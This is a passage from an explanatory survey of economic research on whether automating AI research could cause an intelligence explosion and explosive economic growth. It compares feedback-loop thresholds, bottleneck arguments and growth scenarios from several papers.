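*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes a more general case for scepticism. Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration, and argues that companies need exponentially growing resources, and perhaps better AI too, just to keep up the current pace. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have often underestimated it.

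Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is currently too weak, but they roughly calculate that it falls short by less than a factor of two. They used a figure for AI's help to researchers that they consider too high, which may explain part of the difference.

Each estimate is evidence that an explosion is not already under way. But neither is a good guide to what would happen if AI did all the research, because people still do many of the tasks, which limits how much better AI can help. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger. Naam's estimate would be the strongest evidence against an explosion if it stayed at five to ten while AI took over more of the work.

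### How a temporary spurt could look like an explosion

Even if progress did start to accelerate, it might be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. They give a formula for the case in which AI can improve only one of two necessary processes and the compute costs of the two add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the processes, overall efficiency A satisfies

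1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

As A₂ grows, 1/A₂ shrinks towards zero and A approaches A₁. The process that AI can't improve eventually accounts for almost all of the cost.

The table shows how this could mislead an observer. Initially, the process that AI can improve uses 90 units of compute and the other uses 10. AI repeatedly halves the compute used by the first process, and each halving takes 25 percent less time than the one before.

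| Halving | Months it takes | Total compute cost afterwards | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 55 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 9 | 32.5 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.8 | 21.3 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 5.4% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 11.4 | 4.2% |

Progress accelerates for more than two years, much as it would in a real explosion. It then slows, even though AI is improving its part of the work faster than ever, and overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold. The slowdown would come sooner than the table shows, because the AI doing the research benefits only from overall efficiency. Once that stalled, the halvings would stop getting quicker.

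Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to test because a convincing test may need a large training run. A rise in overall efficiency would therefore be better evidence of a lasting acceleration if it came with faster progress on model designs. An acceleration that stalled could resume if AI learned to improve the process holding it back.

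### How an acceleration could stay narrow

A lasting acceleration could still be limited to the "narrow" abilities that help improve algorithms. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whether "broad", economically useful abilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms and whether that gain shrinks.

Suppose that successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.8 months. If they raise broad ability by 10, 9 and 8.1 percent, progress in broad ability also accelerates, because the time per doubling shrinks faster than the gain. If they raise it by 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, progress in broad ability slows even though algorithms are improving faster.

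The gains might shrink this quickly if practical work required data that better algorithms couldn't replace. AI could then solve famous problems in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry but advance slowly in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that AI that is excellent at raising its test scores might never make the larger discoveries that would give it research taste or let it learn quickly in unfamiliar surroundings.

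But the search for better scores could lead to one of those discoveries by accident. An automated researcher might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either would reduce the need for the data whose scarcity had kept the acceleration narrow.

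## How faster AI research could speed up the whole economy

Faster AI research would speed up medicine, farming and construction only if companies also used the improved models for work outside AI research. Some of that work, such as designing chips or earning the money to buy them, would in turn speed up AI research.

### Loops through chips and through money

Advances in AI software and advances in chips can speed each other up. Suppose a new training method gives a chip company more capable AI engineers, who design a chip that does twice as many calculations for the same price. An AI company that buys the new chips can run twice as many AI researchers on the same budget and have them work on training methods or the next chip. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call this kind of link between fields of research a technological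 feedback loop.

They also describe an economic feedback loop. When AI does some of the work of producing goods and services, output rises, and people can invest part of the extra output in research or in chips that run more AI. This loop can work without any new ideas, because a company can buy more of the chips it already uses.

So far the economic loop has depended mostly on expectations. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, interviewed Anton Korinek, a co-author of the paper who now also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic. Korinek said that investment in AI had grown 2.5-fold in each of the past two years, but that AI's effects were not yet visible in national statistics. Investors therefore seem to be paying for most of the chips with money earned elsewhere in the economy, hoping that returns from AI will cover the cost later.

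The strengths of the feedback loops add up. Suppose that 1 percent more AI research leads to software improvements that allow another 0.8 percent. On its own, this loop fades. But if better chips and higher investment add another 0.3 percent, the total is 1.1 percent and progress accelerates.

### When people were the loop

For most of history, the human workforce grew with technology. Better tools and crops let the same land feed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas led to better tools and crops. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled this process to explain why population growth sped up over a million years (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*).

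Suppose that doubling the level of technology doubles the number of people the land can feed, and that technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people. If technology takes 1,000 years to double the first time, it takes 500 years the second time and 250 the third. The same mathematics applies when AI does all the research, with AI researchers in place of people.

The link between higher output and a larger workforce broke when birth rates fell. Richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output raised income per person instead. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites earlier work that dates the change to around 1900. As population growth slowed during the twentieth century, the growth rate of world output stopped rising, which is what the theory predicts.

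This history is suggestive but far from conclusive. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about how reliable the data on the distant past are and how well a gradual acceleration fits them. Some economists also think institutions, such as secure property rights, explain growth better than population size does. If they are right, adding AI workers might raise growth less than the theory implies.

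AI could restore the link because people can turn output into AI workers by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that standard growth theory then predicts accelerating growth under fairly weak conditions. If AI can do all human work, investment can increase every input to production except natural resources such as land. Doubling those inputs should come close to doubling output, and spending some of that output on research raises output further. Using an estimate for the US economy by Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates as long as a 1 percent increase in inputs raises output by more than 0.68 percent, which is equivalent to output rising by more than about 60 percent when inputs double.

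Scarce land is unlikely to prevent the acceleration at first. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent, which suggests that doubling every other input would raise output by more than 90 percent. They add that resources could become a tighter limit after a long period of growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that even without any technological progress, the economy could grow very fast just by making more AI workers, if they were cheap enough. They estimate that the human brain does about a million billion calculations per second and that chips with this capacity cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year by investing about a fifth of its output, a share Western countries have reached in the past. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers would reduce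 growth only slightly.

This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. By the same formula, a cost of $50,000 would require the economy to invest 46 percent of its output, and a cost of $150,000 would require all of it. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by much more than these costs do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) cites figures up to a thousand times as high. But the calculation holds the price of chips constant, and chips are getting cheaper, so a high cost might only delay the growth.

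Erdil and Besiroglu see about even odds that widespread automation will occur this century and lead to explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate, partly because it relies on economic models that nobody has tested under such conditions.

### How much automation an explosion would need

The argument from population treats AI as a replacement for people in every kind of work. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens if AI takes over different shares of different kinds of work, and derive a condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising:

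f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. The subscripts stand for the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Each β describes how fast ideas get harder to find in its field. α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1−α is the share that goes to labour.

A 1 percent increase in AI labour, the total amount of work that AI can do, illustrates the condition. AI labour depends on the efficiency of the software and the quality and number of chips. Each term in the sum is the further percentage increase in AI labour that the original increase eventually causes.

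- **Software research.** If AI does half the tasks, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.5 percent. Taking λ as 1, this raises software efficiency by 0.5/β_S percent.
- **Hardware research.** The same reasoning applies to the quality of chips, with β_H in place of β_S.
- **Production.** If AI does half the tasks, output rises by 0.5 percent once investment in other machines has caught up. People can then afford 0.5 percent more chips.
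- **Other research.** New ideas raise productivity throughout the economy. Higher productivity leads to more investment, which raises output further, so this term is divided by labour's share of income.

If the four effects add up to more than 1 percent, every increase in AI labour leads to a larger one.

Davidson and colleagues use values of 1 for β_S, 0.2 for β_H and 3.1 for β_A, with labour's share of income near 0.6. With λ at 1, r is 1 for software, 5 for hardware and about 0.32 for other research. The hardware value matches the rough estimate from the history of chip making, and the value for other research matches Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy. The table shows the formula's results for several combinations.

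| What AI automates | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| All research outside software and hardware | 0.54 | Not explosive |
| All software research | 1 | Exactly at the threshold |
| All production of goods and services | 1 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 20 percent of hardware research | 1 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 17 percent of software and hardware research | 1 | At the threshold, after rounding |
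| 13 percent of all four kinds of work | 1 | At the threshold, after rounding |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 | Explosive |

Automating hardware research has by far the largest effect, because new hardware ideas have become harder to find only slowly relative to the field's rate of progress. Automating 1 percent of it contributes as much to the sum as automating 5 percent of software research or more than 9 percent of research outside hardware and software.

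The low thresholds therefore depend on the estimate for chips. Trammell and Korinek point out that this estimate assumes chip research has not benefited from ideas in other industries. If some of the progress in chips came from such ideas, chip researchers achieved less than the estimate assumes, and β_H is too low. With β_H at 0.5, the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20 to 50 percent, and the threshold for all four kinds of work from 13 to 22 percent.

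Software research is exactly at the threshold only because β_S is set to 1, and published estimates of r for software fall both above and below 1. The exact value matters less once the other loops are included. Automating 5 percent of everything else contributes 0.33 to the sum, so fully automated software research has to contribute only 0.67. Growth would then be explosive even if r for software were 0.7, a value at which the software loop alone would fade.

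Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation of that combination, with all of software research and 5 percent of everything else automated, and the economy reached a singularity within six years. Korinek gave Cole a shorter estimate, "as little as three years" after the full automation of AI research. A real economy would reach some limit before a singularity, so the simulation is more useful as a sign that a loop slightly too weak to sustain itself could have enormous effects when combined with a little automation in the rest of the economy.

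All these thresholds are based on the assumption that there are no bottlenecks, however scarce human work becomes. Past automation gives a reason to doubt it. Engineers have used software for decades to lay out and simulate chips. If those tasks count as automated, hardware research may have passed 20 percent automation long ago without causing an explosion.

One possible reply is that the shares should count only tasks that people still do, since the estimates of β already reflect the benefits of earlier automation. Another is that growth accelerates very slowly when the sum is just above 1. But the simplest explanation is that the tasks left to people held back the rest. Davidson and colleagues conclude that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, which is a stronger requirement than automating a fixed share of tasks.

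### Automating research without automating production

Trammell and Korinek reach the apparently opposite conclusion that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

The argument starts with an economy in which machines can do all the work, including making more machines. Even if technology stands still, the number of machines grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how many new machines each one can build in a year. If technology also improves, growth speeds up, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

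A limited supply of land would weaken this effect but leave growth much faster than now. In a model that includes land, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines and other capital. About a third of income now goes to capital, so if technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 percent. At that same rate of progress, if machines replaced all human labour and 5 percent of income went to land, output would grow by 20 percent a year.

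Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. Higher output still pays for more research machines, but r for the economy as a whole is only about a third, so growth would eventually slow if the population stayed constant. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise technology's long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

The conflict with Davidson and colleagues is mostly about what "research" includes. In the table, automating all research outside software and hardware gives a sum of 0.54, which is also too low for an explosion. The difference comes from software and chips, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen more slowly and where progress makes every AI researcher more productive. Trammell and Korinek themselves mention that automated research could cause explosive growth this way even if production always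 needed people.

Trammell and Korinek give two other reasons why research by AI might bring higher returns than research by people has. An economy can expand human research only by adding separate brains that communicate slowly, but it might build larger AI systems that combine knowledge. A growing human research workforce may also have to recruit less able people, while a company can run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that r for human research would be about 0.6, instead of a third, if researchers' average ability did not decline as their numbers grew. An r of 0.6 is still below 1, but with population growth of 1 percent a year, it would let automated research raise the long-run growth of technology to 1.5 percent a year.

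Automated research may speed up the economy less than expected because much of what an economy learns comes from making and using things. If production grew slowly, a million AI researchers could run out of such experience to learn from. AI research itself may face the same shortage if further progress needs records of how people do their jobs.

The long-run results also leave out a potentially large temporary effect. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Even a small part of that capacity could increase research effort many times over before the need for people in production became a serious limit.

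During that period, AI researchers might work out how to automate production. Trammell and Korinek think this could turn a temporary acceleration into a permanent one. Automating research would then matter mainly because it is the quickest way to automate everything else.

### Whether most of the gains would come from research at all

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes that research would be the main source of growth. The response *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* attributes that piece to Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who accept that AI could bring much faster growth, perhaps ten times the current rate or more, but expect it to come mainly from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

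Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is an estimate of where past growth came from. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private-sector research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that publicly funded research contributed about the same. Formal research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

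Innovation may not come mainly from research effort. If companies learn a lot simply by producing things, AI that took over research would not take over all innovation. But the sources of growth are hard to separate. Workers have more and better equipment partly because somebody invented it, and good management practices cannot spread until somebody has developed them.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work would be worth far more than automating research. They estimate that 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times as much as 1 percent more research does. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour.

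That follows if AI can increase both kinds of labour by the same percentage. But while AI workers are scarce, a given number would increase the research workforce by a much larger percentage than the ordinary workforce. Suppose the United States had enough AI workers to add 5 percent to its ordinary workforce. By Epoch AI's figures, using them for ordinary work would raise output by about 3 percent. If researchers and other workers earned similar wages, the same AI workers could double the research workforce, which would eventually raise output by about 9 percent. This somewhat overstates the benefit of research, because research also needs equipment, but it suggests that the first AI workers might be most valuable in research.

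Companies might not use AI systems for research. As Epoch AI points out, most of the benefits of research go to people other than the company that pays for it, so a company may earn more by selling AI for office work. AI companies have a stronger reason to automate their own research, because they can keep a better training method secret and use it in their next model.

Epoch AI also expects AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, Erdil and Barnett judged that only six needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those was among the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. This argument is good for medicine but weaker for AI research, most of which happens on computers. AI companies already use AI for much of their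 programming, while most other jobs have changed far less. If AI automates software and hardware research first, the order of automation would be closer to the scenario in which Davidson and colleagues find an explosion.

### Faster growth without an explosion

Restrepo reaches a calmer conclusion about an economy in which AI can do everything. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with compute, whatever the compute costs. This definition is broader than AGI in the growth sense, which covers only research, but also weaker, because the AI need not be as cheap as people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms and say his central claim is that growth in compute can replace human labour as the source of economic growth.

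Some work, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science, is essential for growth, meaning that an economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is valuable but does not have to increase for the economy to grow. Restrepo shows that if compute keeps increasing, the economy eventually automates all the essential work, because otherwise the fixed amount of human labour would limit growth.

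In the long run, output then grows at the same rate as compute. People can still work, but nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to do the same job with compute. Wages stop rising with output, and the share of income that goes to labour falls towards zero. But Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI.

In Restrepo's model, when AI also does the scientific work, technology can keep improving even if the population shrinks, but growth is steady and exponential, with no singularity. The apparent conflict with Davidson and colleagues comes from Restrepo's assumptions that compute grows at a rate determined outside the model and that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. Under these assumptions, better science can't lead to more chips or endlessly more efficient software, and higher output can't fund faster growth in compute. His result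 shows how an economy would grow if something kept these feedback loops from accelerating, but it is not evidence that they would fail to accelerate.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth depends on letting AI work independently. It compares two extreme scenarios between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only ever assists people. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and people can make more AI workers by investing in chips. Sytsma ran each scenario 1,000 times with different assumptions.

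| Scenario | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI only assists people | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI can work autonomously | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Assistive AI adds little in these simulations, even though it makes researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive. After this one-time boost, the number of people soon limits progress again.

By 2045 the economy with autonomous AI is on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with assistive AI, though a few runs with enormous growth raise this average. At the median growth rates, the economy with autonomous AI would be only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. In about 2 percent of runs it ends up slightly smaller, because AI workers are inefficient and there are too few chips to run many of them.

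Sytsma finds that growth jumps sharply when AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. His report puts the advantage over assistive AI at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year in different places, so its size is unclear. He attributes the jump to AI becoming numerous enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Arithmetic probably explains much of the jump too. If AI and human researchers are equally productive, adding enough AI to raise its share of the workforce from 10 to 50 percent increases total research effort by 80 percent, while going from 50 to 90 percent makes it five times as large. The jump is therefore weak evidence that replacing the last human researchers would have a special effect.

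The gap between the scenarios partly follows from their definitions, since one makes the human population a permanent limit and the other removes that limit. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that the transition causes no disruption and that developers have solved the problem of keeping AI safe, all of which favour autonomous AI. But his model leaves out the technological loop. In the model, AI researchers raise productivity across the economy, but chip prices fall at a fixed rate and research does not make AI itself more efficient. Adding the loop would increase the advantage of autonomy, possibly by a lot.

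Sytsma also uses the simulations to estimate the rough cost of keeping AI in an assistive role. To justify doing so through 2045, the safety and other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how strongly a society prefers to avoid risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative risks catastrophe. The cost would be higher if the gap in growth continued after 2045, when the calculation stops.

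## How steps that stay slow can limit the acceleration

The low thresholds that Davidson and colleagues calculate for explosive growth apply only if there are no bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl applied in the 1960s to machines with many processors, shows how much a bottleneck can limit an overall speedup.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People keep 10 percent of the work and AI does the rest 20 times faster. The project now takes 14.5 days, ten for the people and four and a half for the AI, so it runs 6.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below ten days, a tenfold speed-up. If h is the share of the work that stays slow and s is how much faster the rest becomes,

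Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1−h)/s)

Cutting the human share from 10 to 5 percent, with AI no faster than before, would make the project 10.3 times faster. With the share still at 10 percent, even infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times faster. Once AI is fast, shrinking the slow part of the work helps more than further speeding up the rest.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a company can run many projects at once. A laboratory that waits a year for one result can wait for a hundred others at the same time, if it has the staff and equipment. The limit on a whole economy's acceleration therefore also depends on how much of the slow input is available and whether anything else can replace it.

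### Inputs that need each other

Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of two inputs, analysis and experiments:

Output = 2 / (1/analysis + 1/experiments)

If analysis and experiments both start at 1, output is 1. Raising analysis to 10 raises output to 1.82, and making analysis infinite raises it only to 2. With an ordinary average, infinite analysis would give infinite output, because enough analysis could replace any number of experiments.

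Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At 0, one input can't replace the other at all. At 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input is enough for unlimited output. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity between researchers and compute.

Low substitutability also explains what economists call Baumol's cost disease. As machines made food and manufactured goods cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on services that improved slowly. Doubling farm productivity again would now add little to total output. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The same could happen in research if AI made analysis almost free and laboratories spent nearly all their money on experiments.

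### What infinite automation would be worth

Charles Jones calls such scarce tasks "weak links". He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some of the economy's work and nothing else changed. If that work accounts for a share s of GDP and the elasticity of substitution is ε, output rises by a factor of

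(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

The table applies this formula to software and to all work a person could do remotely on a computer, which is assumed to make up a third of GDP.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Gain if ε is 0.3 | Gain if ε is 0.5 | Gain if ε is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 18% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. The 18 percent gain seems very small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. This is partly because the calculation holds everything else constant, which leaves the people who used to do the cognitive work idle. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

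Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past growth depended on removing weak links. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. In the main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

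Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas, which allow further automation. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even this explosion takes decades, because nearly all the weak links must disappear first.

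Even a few tasks that always required people would eventually make a huge difference. If these were 5 percent of all tasks, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. But in the slower simulation, whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. The dispute about the next few decades is therefore mostly about the pace of automation, and much less about whether some jobs will always need a person.

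The model assumes that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research and other work at the same pace. This weakens it as a reply to Davidson and colleagues, because it can't represent AI taking over software and chip research years before anything else, the order that they think could set off an explosion.

According to Jones and Tonetti, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones also starts from each task's share of costs, but applies the approach to the production of ideas. Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Charles Jones, suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development. If half of a field's research budget pays for work AI could do and half for physical experiments, then with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive AI would double the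 field's research output. If experiments took only a tenth of the budget, output would rise tenfold.

### Where innovation has to wait

The share of physical work varies a lot between sciences. According to research by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors, described in EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), scientific output would double in some fields and rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI took over the nonphysical work. By Amdahl's law, output doubles if half of the work stays as slow as before, and rises 15-fold if about 7 percent does. So even if AI met the same standard in every science, it would speed up some far more than others.

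In biology, the work that remains includes laboratory testing. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that attach to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). People had to test all the designs in a laboratory to find out which ones did.

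At that success rate, a laboratory tests about nine designs for each one that binds. Better AI could cut that number towards one, making the same laboratory up to nine times as productive at this step. Any further gain would have to come from more laboratories or quicker tests. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, since a protein can bind to its target and still be toxic or ineffective.

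Clinical trials can limit how much AI speeds up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, including seven years of trials. If AI did the other three years' work in a day, the drug would still take seven years. Some of that time is unavoidable, because a trial that measures five-year survival must last at least five years. But AI could increase the number of new drugs without shortening any trial. If it raised the share of candidates that succeed from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs.

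Covid-19 vaccines are evidence for both sides. Scientists designed the first ones within weeks of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise them until that December. Almost all the delay came from testing and manufacturing, which supports the argument about bottlenecks. Yet less than a year was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and the disease was so common that trials quickly produced clear results. Much of the usual delay therefore came from money and procedure, which an emergency could change. Trials for a rare disease that progresses slowly would be much harder to speed up.

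Slow construction can limit AI itself. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) cites estimates that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, and warns that an energy shortage could delay AI's spread. AI can design a power line in minutes, but the owner still needs land, permits, transformers and people to build it.

New methods then have to reach the companies that could use them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. The main reasons companies had not invested in AI in 2025 were immature technology, untrained workers, privacy concerns and uncertainty about what AI could do, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. Better AI would directly address the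 immature technology, and perhaps the lack of training if it needed less skill to use, but it would do little about privacy. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, explains that adopting AI can temporarily raise a company's costs while it reorganises, so measured productivity can fall even as the technology improves.

### Why some economists expect 5 percent and not 10

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They show that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth if one chooses the right numbers, but argue that the real economy probably won't satisfy all the assumptions such a model needs.

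They recommend thinking about how rich a country will become before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the usual US rate of about 2 percent. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Since growth would have to build up gradually from 2 percent, it would need to be even faster in the later years. This exercise is a good check on casual forecasts because it shows how much would have to change. It isn't evidence against rapid growth, since people who expect AI to do all human work already expect an enormous change.

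Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. They might instead spend more on goods that depend on scarce materials, on personal relationships or on jobs too messy to automate.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
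4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a large part of the gains.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

These assumptions are not independent. AI that automated research would probably help to automate other work too, and might also improve defences against cyberattacks. Treating the assumptions as independent can therefore make the outcome look too unlikely, even if each one is plausible. Five independent assumptions with an 80 percent chance each would all hold only about a third of the time.

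The fifth assumption may not be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would exceed 30 percent a year without any technological progress if AI workers were cheap enough. The first two assumptions seem much harder to drop, because they amount to assuming that no large weak link remains.

Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet and still be wrong about 10 percent growth, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2036.

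### Anthropic's three scenarios

Moll and Imas also cite Anthropic's own economic model, in which only one of three scenarios reaches double-digit growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the scenarios but does not assign them probabilities.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Adds less than half a percentage point by 2030 |
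| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Raises growth to about twice its normal rate |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | Raises growth to 15 percent by 2030 |

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains the model behind its scenarios. Anton Korinek also worked with Davidson on the conditions for an explosion. That he and Charles Jones could build one model together suggests that much of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

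The substantial scenario shows the effect of slow adoption. By the start of 2030, AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks, but people use it only 40 percent of the time when they could. AI is therefore involved in 12 percent of the work, where it cuts costs by a little over a third. Multiplying that share of work by the cost reduction and by labour's share of the economy gives a productivity gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because companies also invest in more equipment. If people used AI at every opportunity, the same rough calculation would give a productivity gain of about 8 percent, even with no improvement in the technology.

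In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Anthropic thinks this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Even then, faster innovation in the rest of the economy adds almost nothing. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this is because physical tasks hold back research and extra research takes decades to have its full effect.

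That result is weak evidence against AI-driven innovation, because the model allows for little of it. In the model, research spending is a share of GDP, so research can grow only about as fast as the economy, whereas a company with enough chips could start millions of AI researchers at once. The model also doesn't let new ideas improve AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating AI's effect on technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment than a serious possibility.

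In the scenarios, nearly all of the 15 percent growth comes from AI doing existing cognitive work, without capable robots and with almost no contribution from faster science. We therefore can't conclude from slow laboratories alone that growth must stay below 10 percent. To rule out double-digit growth by 2030, we would also have to argue that AI won't become capable enough, or that companies won't adopt it fast enough, to take over that much cognitive work.

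### How automation could outrun the bottlenecks

All the ceilings above assume that some fixed share of the work stays slow. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over human tasks quickly enough to more than offset the drag from those not yet automated. Growth then never reaches the ceiling, because AI removes each bottleneck soon after it starts to matter.

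In Jones and Tonetti's model, when capital's share of income is steady, annual growth in output per person equals 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve, plus about 1.4 times the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. By their measure, that share fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, halving about every 40 years. Growth of 10 percent a year would require it to halve about every ten years, and growth of 30 percent, about every three and a half. Growth would keep accelerating only if each halving took less time than the one before.

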